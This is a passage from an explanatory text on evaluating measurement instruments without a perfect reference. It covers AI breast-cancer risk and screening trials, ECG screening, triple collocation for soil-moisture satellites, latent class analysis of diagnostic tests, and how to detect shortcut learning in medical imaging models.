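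Results for subgroups were weaker. In the full study, the developers could not show acceptable calibration for women who had breast implants, were Asian, were under 50, or were 65 or older. With current cancers excluded, they could show it in only two of 13 subgroups: White women and women scanned on one of the two compatible machines. This doesn't prove that the model is badly calibrated for the other subgroups, because some were small and some failures are expected by chance across so many tests. But small numbers are a less convincing explanation for Black women, who had 28,761 of the mammograms.

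The developers also checked how much a score depends on the particular image. Altering images to imitate the differences between a woman's successive mammograms changed the score by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though usually by much less. Swapping one image for another valid image from the same visit changed it by an average of 0.4 points. A change of that size could move a woman's score from 1.5% to 1.9%, across the lower guideline limit.

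The FDA order requires developers of any future device of this type to fix their test plan in advance, test on data independent of the training data, justify their reference standard, and compare predicted with observed risk across the whole range and within important subgroups. They must also list known limitations on the label, monitor accuracy once the device is in use, and tell users about its current performance.

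RSNA's *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025) reports a larger study of the model, using about 245,000 mammograms from 2011 to 2017. Among women with predicted risks above 3%, 5.9% developed cancer within five years, compared with 1.3% of those with predicted risks below 1.7%. The difference by breast density, which many American states require clinics to report to women, was much smaller. Cancer developed in 3.2% of women with dense breasts and 2.7% of the others. The comparison favors the AI a little, because it leaves out women with intermediate AI scores but includes all women when grouping by density. If the figures include cancers that were already visible, as the FDA study's headline result did, they also overstate how well the model predicts new ones. Even so, the gap between the AI's risk groups is large, though about 94 of every 100 women in the high-risk group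 were not diagnosed within five years.

### Why outcomes can't confirm one woman's risk

Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 women a 3% risk of cancer. A second model gives half of them a 1% risk and the other half 5%. Thirty women develop cancer, five from the second model's low-risk half and 25 from its high-risk half. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but no woman gets the same risk from both.

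The second model is more useful because it separates the women better. Its AUC is 0.67, about the same as Clairity Breast's when current cancers are excluded, while the first model's is 0.5. But a third model might split the 5% group into women at 2% and women at 8% and also be calibrated. A woman's risk therefore depends on which other women a model groups her with. The FDA summary defines the Allix5 score as the expected proportion of women with similar mammograms who will develop cancer. A follow-up study can show that this proportion is right, but neither the study nor a woman's own outcome can show that 5% is the one correct figure for her.

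### Accuracy and benefit

A correct reading helps a patient only if somebody acts on it and the action works. Researchers usually test this with a randomised trial that compares patients whose doctors have the AI with patients whose doctors don't.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on the largest such trial in breast screening, which included nearly 106,000 women in Sweden. In the AI group, the system marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

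The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a reduction of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore established that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, the limit its designers had set. It did not establish a reduction, although ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

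Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% in the control group, with no more false alarms. These percentages correspond to about 340 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 260 in the control group, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. The next screening round would probably have found some of the extra cancers. Others might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. The improvement was in invasive cancers, not the earliest, non-invasive kind, so it is less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless. Showing that screening with AI helps women live longer would take a longer trial.

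Cardiology trials have tested AI that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The AI looks for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to measure this. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials with 37,467 participants. New diagnoses were 36% more common in the AI groups, or about one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. In the two trials that let doctors decide whether to order an ultrasound, they ordered about as many with the AI as without it.

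In the third trial, which enrolled pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria, the protocol required an ultrasound at the start for every woman in the AI group. Scanning everyone in one group would find more cases there even if the AI were useless, so verification bias can affect a randomised trial too. The trial was small and probably had little effect on the combined result. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on diagnoses as high in their text and low in their table. The lower rating seems better justified, partly because the doctors knew which patients had AI results.

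The AI's false-alarm rate is also uncertain because some flagged patients never had an ultrasound. Ahmed and colleagues say that in the American trial, about 19.5% of the flagged patients who had an ultrasound had a low ejection fraction. But *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* appears to give 19.5% as the share of all flagged patients who received the diagnosis. If that is correct, the AI was right more often than Ahmed and colleagues suggest, because the 19.5% figure counts flagged patients who were never scanned as false alarms.

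Some real false alarms may also be useful. According to Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, these systems can identify people whose ultrasound is normal but who are more likely to develop a weak heart later. The AI may be detecting early disease, or signs of age and other risk factors. Either way, the flag is wrong as a claim that the heart is weak today, and a claim about future risk would need its own follow-up study.

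More diagnoses could plausibly improve health, since there is evidence that treating a weak heart before symptoms appear can help. But the combined analysis counted diagnoses, not hospital admissions or deaths. A trial that counted admissions and deaths would also avoid much of the verification problem, because hospitals record them whether or not anyone ordered an ultrasound.

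## Estimating error when every measurement is imperfect

When no reference standard is accurate enough to serve as the truth, a tester can compare the readings of several imperfect instruments and estimate all their errors at once. But the tester has to assume that the instruments' errors are unrelated, and often can't check this from the readings alone.

Comparing two instruments shows how much they disagree, but not how much of the error belongs to each. If a satellite and a computer model of soil moisture typically differ by 0.05 m³/m³, the satellite could be nearly perfect and the model poor, or the other way round. Testers often assume that one of the two is right. A third instrument provides some evidence about which one is wrong. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen, 2012) describes a quick way to use it, which is to plot each pair of instruments against each other. The best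 instrument is the one left out of the pair with the widest scatter.

### Triple collocation

The full method, called triple collocation, comes from Stoffelen (1998), in *Toward the true near-surface wind speed*, which applied it to winds from buoys, a satellite radar and a weather model. It assumes that each instrument's reading X depends on the true value T as follows:

X₁ = a₁ + b₁T + e₁
X₂ = a₂ + b₂T + e₂
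X₃ = a₃ + b₃T + e₃

Here a is a constant offset, b is the instrument's scale (how much its reading rises when the true value rises by one unit), and e is a random error that averages zero.

The covariance of two instruments, such as C₁₂, measures how strongly their readings rise and fall together. If the errors are unrelated to the truth and to each other, the readings move together only because both follow T. With V as the variance of T, this gives

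C₁₂ = b₁b₂V, C₁₃ = b₁b₃V, C₂₃ = b₂b₃V

Multiplying C₁₂ by C₁₃ and dividing by C₂₃ leaves b₁²V, the part of instrument 1's variance that comes from real changes in the quantity. The rest of its variance, C₁₁, must be error:

error variance of instrument 1 = C₁₁ − C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃

The same formula with the subscripts swapped gives the other two error variances. Siu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Summarizing multiple aspects of triple collocation analysis in a single diagram* that three instruments supply six equations (three variances and three covariances) for seven unknowns (three scales, three error variances and V). The formula still works because it needs only the product b₁²V, not b₁ and V separately.

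Suppose a passive satellite sensor, a satellite radar and a computer model all report soil moisture on the same scale, so every b is 1. The true values have a variance of 0.0036, and the errors have standard deviations of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05. The variances of the readings are then 0.0052, 0.0045 and 0.0061, and all three covariances are 0.0036. For the passive sensor, the formula gives

0.0052 − (0.0036 × 0.0036)/0.0036 = 0.0016

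The square root is 0.04, which is correct. The formula also recovers the other two errors.

Now suppose the passive sensor and the radar share some of their errors, perhaps because thick vegetation disturbs both, and the covariance of these errors is 0.0008. The covariance of their readings rises to 0.0044, and nothing else changes.

| | True error | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the satellites share errors |
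|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sensor | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Radar | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Computer model | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

The formula treats the shared error as a real change in soil moisture because it appears in two instruments' readings. The radar therefore looks three times as accurate as it is, and the computer model looks worse because its estimates don't show the same false change. A tester who knew that all three used the same scale would notice that the covariances should have been equal. But the scales are usually unknown, so a high covariance could just mean that both satellites respond strongly to moisture.

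### What the method assumes and what it cannot find

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three instruments measure the same thing | A probe samples one spot and a satellite averages a whole region | Real differences between the spot and the region count as error |
| Readings follow the truth in a straight line | A wind sensor becomes less sensitive in strong winds | Part of the curve counts as random error |
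| Scales and error sizes stay constant | Growing crops make a sensor noisier in summer | The result is an average that may be wrong for summer |
| Errors do not depend on the true value | Software cuts off readings below zero or above the most water the soil can hold | Estimates can be far off in very dry or very wet places |
| Errors of different instruments are unrelated | Two products use the same temperature forecast | The related pair looks too good and the other instrument too bad |

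Gruber (2016), in *Estimation of error structures in remotely sensed soil*, works out how the error estimates change when the instruments cover areas of different sizes. If a probe is compared with two satellites that have similar footprints, the method assigns all of the extra error to the probe and the satellites' error estimates stay correct, so researchers can use it to estimate a station's sampling error. If all three instruments cover areas of different sizes, only the error estimate for the one with the middle-sized area is correct.

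The tester also needs enough matched readings, which Vogelzang and Stoffelen say typically take a year to collect. Soil moisture changes slowly, so readings from consecutive days partly repeat each other. To account for this in the margin of error, Gruber and colleagues recommend redrawing the data at random in blocks of consecutive readings, at least 1,000 times, and measuring how much the estimates vary.

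Even when every assumption holds, the method can't detect constant offsets, because they don't affect variances or covariances. Comparing two thermometers likewise doesn't reveal a bias they share. The method also can't put the results on an absolute scale unless the tester assumes that one instrument is correctly calibrated. *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products* (Balasubramaniam and Ruf, 2025) reports simulations in which a reference whose scale was wrong by 20% made the error estimates wrong by about 20% too.

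The method also cannot detect a random error that all three instruments share, because it counts whatever they have in common as the truth. If part of each instrument's total error in the example is a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the error estimates fall to 0.035, 0.022 and 0.046.

### SMAP, SMOS and ASCAT

In *Global-scale Evaluation of SMAP, SMOS and ASCAT Soil Moisture Products*, Chen, Crow and colleagues used triple collocation to compare three satellite products over most of the world's land, far beyond the few sites with dense probe networks. The data covered two years from March 2015. Because SMAP and SMOS are both passive sensors, while ASCAT is a radar, the team put SMAP and SMOS in separate trios, each with ASCAT and a computer model from the European weather centre, ECMWF.

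Instead of error variances, they reported each product's correlation with the unknown truth, R, which comes from the same covariances:

R₁² = C₁₂C₁₃/(C₁₁C₂₃)

For the passive sensor in the worked example, R² is 0.0036/0.0052, or 69%, and R is 0.83.

The average correlations were 0.76 for SMAP, 0.66 for SMOS and 0.63 for ASCAT. SMAP had the highest correlation in 52% of the map cells, and SMOS and ASCAT each had the highest in 24%. The team subtracted a 30-day moving average from every record before the analysis, so these figures measure how well a satellite tracks short-term changes such as a rainstorm or a dry week. A satellite that mismeasured the difference between summer and winter could still score well. The map also omits many deserts, where radar and passive-sensor readings often move in opposite directions and the method fails.

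To check for shared errors, Chen and colleagues added ground probes as a fourth data set at more than 200 sites. At most of these sites, ASCAT's errors were positively correlated with those of the passive sensors. The median correlation was 0.19 with SMAP and 0.15 with SMOS, and at a quarter of the sites it was above about 0.35. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.19 would change the three estimates to 0.037, 0.026 and 0.052. Chen and colleagues concluded that their global correlations were probably 0.05 to 0.10 too high, but that the comparison between satellites was sound because the correlations for all three were too high by similar amounts.

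That seems right for SMAP's lead but is less clear for SMOS's small lead over ASCAT, because at the probe sites the method overstated SMOS's correlation by 0.05 and ASCAT's by 0.07 or 0.12, depending on the trio. Correcting for this would widen SMOS's lead.

The team was also reassured that ASCAT got nearly the same scores in both trios. Gruber and colleagues recommend this kind of check, but it can miss errors that ASCAT shares with both passive sensors, since those errors inflate its score in each trio. Changing the computer model was a better test of a different concern, that SMOS might share errors with the model because its software uses temperature forecasts from ECMWF, which also supplied the model in the trio. When the team used a NASA model instead, the differences between satellites stayed about the same.

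Triple collocation can also show whether filtering an instrument's data reduces its error. Siu and colleagues compared three estimates of how much airborne dust, salt and smoke blocked light over the western Atlantic, where there was no ground station. An aircraft instrument called a polarimeter had the largest error, 0.064. After they discarded about half the data, using a score for how well the polarimeter's software fitted its measurements, the error fell to 0.044. The lower figure applies only to the data they kept, which may have been the easier cases.

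### How often independence fails

*Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis* (2014) tested the method's assumptions on soil moisture estimates from a radar, a passive sensor and a computer model at four watersheds with many probes. Some errors depended on the true soil moisture, but errors shared between instruments distorted the results much more. As a result, triple collocation generally made the estimates look more accurate than they were.

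Balasubramaniam and Ruf examined about two million matched wind measurements from three kinds of satellite instrument: a radar, a passive sensor, and receivers that pick up navigation signals reflected from the sea. The three appeared to have related errors even though their physics differed, possibly because developers trained the software on the same or similar wind data.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated each satellite's error as its difference from the same weather record, ERA5. Any mistake in ERA5 then appears in every satellite's "error". If ERA5 and two satellites had independent errors of equal size, the two sets of differences would still correlate at 0.5. The products are known to be connected, though, because ERA5 takes in data from the radar and the passive sensor, and the developers of the reflected-signal product used ERA5 to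 tune their software.

In the same researchers' simulations, the estimates became unstable when the correlation between two instruments' errors passed about 30% in one experiment and 50% in another. The limit depends on the instruments. When two instruments on the same scale share errors, the estimated error variance of the more precise one reaches zero once the correlation equals its error standard deviation divided by the other's. That correlation is 0.03/0.04, or 75%, in the worked example, but it could be 20% for a very precise instrument paired with a noisy one.

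Beyond that point the formula gives a negative variance, which is impossible and is a sign that an assumption has failed or that there are too few data. Gruber and colleagues take the absolute value to remove negative results caused by chance, but this also hides those caused by a failed assumption. A positive result doesn't prove independence, as the radar's estimate of 0.010 shows.

### Using more data sets

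With three instruments, the tester has six equations and, after combining scale and truth, six unknowns. Nothing is left over to test the assumptions. A fourth instrument brings ten equations and eight unknowns, so the tester can estimate a shared error instead of assuming that it is zero. If only instruments 1 and 2 share errors, then

covariance of their errors = C₁₂ − C₁₃C₂₄/C₃₄

Adding an independent fourth instrument, on the same scale as the others, to the worked example gives 0.0044 − 0.0036, which recovers the 0.0008. The equation C₁₃C₂₄ = C₁₄C₂₃ remains as a check. But the tester has to decide in advance which pair might share errors, and every other pair has to have independent errors.

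Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. *Nonparametric triple collocation* (Nearing, 2017) drops the requirement that readings be linearly related to the truth. The equations then no longer have a unique solution, so the method gives a conservative bound on the error instead of a single estimate. Wu (2023) checked error estimates that vary over time against ground measurements around the world and found the method less effective in croplands than on other types of land.

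### Latent class analysis for yes-or-no tests

Many instruments answer yes or no instead of giving a quantity. In *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980), S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of such tests without a gold standard. Their approach is a form of latent class analysis, called "latent" because nobody observes who is really ill.

Two tests sort people into four groups: positive on both, positive only on A, positive only on B, and negative on both. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent figures. For one population, the five unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of people who are ill. If the tests work equally well in a second population, it adds three figures but only one unknown, its own share of ill people, which makes six figures and six unknowns in total.

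| Design | Known shares | Unknowns if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, three populations | 9 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

The two populations must have different rates of illness, or the second adds no information. The tester must also assume that the tests do better than chance, because the equations have a second solution in which the ill and the healthy are swapped. It is often doubtful that the tests work equally well in both populations, as the method assumes. Hospital patients tend to be sicker than people whose illness is found by screening, and advanced disease is usually easier to detect.

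Two tests are independent here if, among ill people, a miss on one doesn't make a miss on the other more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among healthy people. Suppose each test detects 80% of ill people and correctly clears 95% of healthy people, and the illness rates in two populations are 10% and 50%. If the tests' mistakes were independent, both would miss the same 4% of ill people. Suppose instead that both miss the same 10%, because some tumours are too faint for either test to detect.

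Solving the six equations then gives a sensitivity of 88% for each test instead of 80%, and illness rates of 9% and 45% instead of 10% and 50%. The specificity is correct. The wrong estimates fit the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. If both tests missed the same 20% of ill people, the equations would give a sensitivity of 101%, which would reveal the problem unless the software capped the answer at 100%.

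Allowing for dependence adds two more unknowns, one for the ill and one for the healthy. Three populations would give nine facts and nine unknowns, but the equations would still have no unique solution, and more populations would not help. Each population's results mix the pattern among ill people with the pattern among healthy people, and the data never show either pattern alone. The tester needs outside information, such as a group of people known to be healthy or another test that fails for different reasons.

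### Ranking imaging methods without a gold standard

*Objective comparison of quantitative imaging modalities without the use of a gold standard* (2002), by John Hoppin, Matthew Kupinski and colleagues, describes a related method from medical physics for scans that estimate a quantity, such as the heart's ejection fraction. Like triple collocation, it treats each scanning method's reading as a straight-line function of the true value plus noise. It also assumes a general shape for the distribution of true values across patients, then searches for the offsets, scales and noise levels that make the observed readings most likely. The assumed shape adds information that triple collocation lacks, so the method can also estimate offsets and scales, but those estimates depend on the shape being about right.

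The technique ranks imaging methods by noise divided by scale. Suppose one method's reading rises by 0.5 points for each one-point rise in the true value, with a noise of 2 points, while a second method's reading rises by 1 point, with a noise of 3 points. The ratios are 4 and 3, so the second method is better at telling patients apart, even though it is noisier. The technique originally assumed that noise was independent between imaging methods, which is unlikely if several programs process the same scan. Ziping Liu, Abhinav Jha and colleagues later extended it to correlated noise.

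STAPLE, a method that Simon Warfield, Kelly Zou and William Wells published in 2004, estimates the true outline of a tumour from the pixels that several experts or programs have marked as part of it. The software scores each expert or program against this estimate, then recalculates the outline with more weight on those that scored well. It repeats these two steps until the results barely change. If three experts trained at one hospital include the swelling around a tumour and a fourth correctly leaves it out, the software will probably adopt the larger outline and give the fourth expert the lowest score.

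### Arguing that errors are independent

The tester usually can't prove independence from the readings, and has to argue for it from what is known about how the instruments work and who made them. The most common argument is that the instruments use different physics. Gruber and colleagues say that researchers usually expect probes, computer models, radars and passive sensors to have mostly independent errors. But Chen and colleagues cite a study in which SMAP shared fewer errors with SMOS, which uses the same physics, than with ASCAT, which doesn't. Different physics protects against some shared faults in the sensors, but not against vegetation that disturbs both signals or a temperature forecast that both programs use.

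For learned instruments, the training data matter at least as much. Two mammogram models from rival companies may have learned from the same hospital's records, and different language models often learn from much of the same text. Suppose two models each have an error of 0.04, of which mistakes in the labels they both learned from contribute 0.02. The shared variance is 0.0004 out of 0.0016, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 even if everything else about the models differs. A tester should therefore ask each developer for the source of the labels, any earlier model the developer started from, and every outside input the software uses.

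Having different makers is weak evidence by itself that instruments err independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people or teams write programs separately from the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People working separately can still make the same mistake if part of the problem is hard.

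The tester can make a stronger argument by comparing what makes each instrument fail. Radio interference, for example, badly affects SMOS over parts of Europe, where ASCAT often does better. The tester can list the conditions known to cause errors in each instrument and look for any that appear on more than one list. For a radiologist and a mammogram model, dense tissue and very small tumours would probably appear on both lists, while tiredness would appear only on the radiologist's. The tester can then compare the instruments separately in cases with and without the shared conditions.

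Where some true values are available, the tester should measure the correlation between errors directly. About 400 independent cases are enough to estimate a weak correlation to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. But the result applies to cases similar to the ones tested, and cases with available true values may be easier than the rest.

If doubt remains, the tester can subtract a plausible amount of shared error from the covariance of the suspect pair and recalculate the results. Suppose a tester who doesn't know the instruments' scales finds the covariances from the first worked example, and can't rule out a correlation of 0.35 between the errors of the passive sensor and the radar, which corresponds to a shared covariance of about 0.00065. Subtracting it raises the estimated error of the passive sensor from 0.040 to 0.047 and that of the radar from 0.030 to 0.039, and lowers that of the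 computer model from 0.050 to 0.041. The passive sensor now seems less accurate than the computer model instead of more accurate, so the tester can't say which of the two is better without stronger evidence about the shared error.

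## Finding out what the model actually responds to

An instrument can match its reference values by responding to something that usually accompanies the quantity it is meant to measure. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. The instrument fails on cases where the two don't go together. A bigger test set from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the two go together there as well.

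### A collapsed-lung model that relied on the treatment

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and noticed that many had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without.

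An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and a patient with a drain is already being treated. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it. The overall score hid this, much as an oximeter's overall error can hide its bias on darker skin. The gap between patients with and without drains is strong evidence that the model used the drain as a shortcut, but it isn't proof, because the cases with drains may also have had more accurate labels.

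Newer models have the same problem. On a balanced test set, a classifier described in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) overestimated probabilities for patients with drains and underestimated them for patients without. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other known shortcuts, including surgeons' ink marks in skin photographs, the letters marking left and right on X-rays, and the make of the scanner.

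### Race in X-rays

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally think is impossible. On chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

The researchers tested possible explanations one at a time but never found the feature responsible. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. The models still predicted race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays, and a ninth of the image was usually enough.

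A diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut, for example by giving lower scores to a group in which hospitals had recorded a disease less often. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to do something like this, but their own experiments tested only whether models can predict race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, point out that a model that can identify race doesn't necessarily use it. They trained models to diagnose disease, and a classifier trained to predict race from those models' internal features reached an AUC of only 0.64.

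*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. None differed significantly between races in how well it ranked patients with a finding above those without. But with the same decision threshold for all patients, false-alarm rates differed significantly between races for 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 models at the other, with a median of 6.

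A shortcut could produce this pattern. If a model added 0.1 to the score of everyone in one group, the ranking within that group, and so its AUC, would stay the same, but more of its healthy members would cross the threshold. Equal AUCs are therefore poor evidence that a model ignores race. The pattern doesn't show that the models use race either, because it could also arise if one group's patients were older or had more other illnesses.

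It is also unclear what the race-predicting models respond to. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used an AI system to describe differences between sets of X-rays, and the system attributed race prediction to how hospitals take the images, not to anatomy. This is weak evidence, because the system's top answer was right only 47% of the time on a benchmark with known differences. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction from heart ultrasounds didn't carry over well between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

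### Two temperature models and measurement stability

Two models can also disagree about a quantity when both pass every standard test. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from an air-quality station's other readings. Both used absolute and relative humidity. Model A also used sensors aimed at carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B used sensors aimed at hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of the record, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%.

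The two models had similar errors, and their stated ranges contained the true temperature about equally often. Adding noise to the inputs made both worse at a similar rate. They were interchangeable by the usual standards, but the difference between their readings changed systematically with the temperature.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose model A overstates every difference from 20 °C by 10% and model B understates it by 10%. If the true temperatures average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, both models have a typical error of 0.8 °C and no average bias. They agree at 20 °C, but when the true temperature is 35 °C, A reads 36.5 °C and B reads 33.5 °C.

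Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. A learned measurement is stable if all the models that the training procedure could legitimately have produced give about the same reading for the same observation, wherever the measurand keeps its meaning. In symbols, for any two such models m₁ and m₂, any observation o and any context c,

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

Testing a single trained model cannot establish stability, because stability depends on how models from different training runs compare. A tester with only model A could measure its error at every temperature and still not know that another training run would have produced model B.

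The experiment shows that instability can occur but is weak evidence of how common it is. A physical law links absolute humidity, relative humidity and temperature, so any two determine the third, but the relationship is curved. A linear model can't fit that curve and may use the gas sensors to compensate, which could explain part of the disagreement. It is also debatable whether models with different inputs count as products of the same procedure.

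Žliobaitė argues that when such models disagree, the measurement is not well defined, and testers aren't entitled to call one valid and the other invalid. That seems too strong where a good reference exists, since a thermometer would show which model was closer at 35 °C. The argument is more persuasive for something like a belief inside another AI model, where no reference could settle the disagreement. Žliobaitė acknowledges that stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, ten collapsed-lung models could agree perfectly because they all rely on chest drains.

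### Five checks

Metrologists call something an influence quantity if it affects the reading without affecting the quantity being measured. When a machinist measures a rod with a micrometer, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity. For a learned instrument, the tester can start with a list of suspected influences and run these checks in order.

| Check | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
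| 1. Vary one influence and keep the measurand fixed | The reading barely changes, so this influence doesn't matter over the range tested | The reading changes, so the instrument responds to the influence |
| 2. Vary the measurand and keep the influences fixed | The reading follows the measurand | The reading barely changes, so earlier agreement came from the influences |
| 3. Remove a suspected cue | Accuracy holds, so the instrument doesn't need the cue | Accuracy falls, because the instrument relied on the cue or because the removal damaged the image |
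| 4. Test at new sites and on new devices | Accuracy holds, so the instrument works there | Accuracy falls, so some difference between sites matters, though the test doesn't identify it |
| 5. Retrain several times and plot the disagreement | Differences are small and have no pattern, so the choice of training run matters little | Differences follow a pattern, so the reading depends on which model the developers happened to train |

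**Varying an influence.** A tester could digitally add a drain to 100 X-rays and compare each new score with the original score. If the scores rise by 6 percentage points on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 1 point and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The tester should also look at the individual changes, because an influence that raises half the scores and lowers the other half may average to zero. Editing can itself leave traces, so as a control, the tester should add a harmless object to the same original X-rays in the same way.

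**Varying the measurand.** An instrument that gave every patient the same score would pass the drain test, so the tester also has to show that the instrument responds to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a separate model could identify the hospital from more than 99.9% of the images. The pneumonia model scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. It did detect pneumonia, but the difference between hospitals raised its score on the mixed set considerably.

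Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison, because the researchers changed the suspected cause themselves.

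Testers can also measure a model's accuracy within groups of patients whom doctors would have considered about equally likely to be ill before the scan. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), the AUC for detecting fluid in the lungs was 0.900 among the quarter of patients least likely to have it and 0.812 among the quarter most likely to. A single overall figure would overstate the model's accuracy in patients whose doctors already suspect the disease.

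**Removing a cue.** Sutariya and Petersen retrained their models on X-rays cropped to the area around the lungs. On images from an outside hospital, which supplied no training data, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis stayed about the same. They conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. At the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping did not reduce race prediction, and the average difference in diagnostic accuracy between races rose slightly. Blacking out everything except the lungs reduced race prediction more, but the AUC for diagnosis at the outside hospital fell from 0.742 to 0.696.

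To find out whether a model uses a cue, the tester has to remove the cue from the images and give them to that same model. Retraining without the cue only shows whether a model can manage without it. Removing the measurand and leaving everything else also helps. If a model still detects pneumonia with the lungs covered, it must be using something else in the image.

Zech and colleagues' model fell from an AUC of 0.931 to 0.815 when tested on data from Indiana. That data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. A model can struggle as much with data from a new period as with data from a new site. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model scored 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, much of it collected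 later.

A good result at a new site doesn't rule out a shortcut. A model that relies on chest drains, for example, may do well there too, because hospitals everywhere use them. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for prostate biopsies, warns that results will be too optimistic if the validation data have the same link between scanner and diagnosis as the training data. The tester should therefore look for sites where the suspected link is weaker or reversed.

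**Retraining.** The tester trains several models with different random starting points and different samples of the data, and with other reasonable designs if possible. The tester then has to compare their readings case by case, because models can differ even when their overall scores are similar, as with the two temperature models. For each pair of models, the tester plots the difference between their readings against the average of the two. Plotting the difference against one model's reading can create a false slope, because that model's random error then affects both axes. A constant gap suggests an offset between the models, and a slope suggests that they use different scales. The tester should repeat the plot for each site and patient group, since models that agree overall may disagree about one of them.

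### Heat maps and internal analysis

Testers can run these checks only on influences that somebody has thought of, but explanation methods can suggest others. One such method is a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* used heat maps on models that predicted race from heart MRI scans. The maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts, not the heart. This suggested that the models relied on areas outside the heart, and the researchers confirmed it by editing the images. The models still predicted race accurately after the heart was removed, but accuracy fell when the images were cropped tightly around the heart.

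Heat maps were much less useful for chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues found no region that consistently mattered, and when they covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. Heat maps work poorly for finding a cue that is spread over the whole image.

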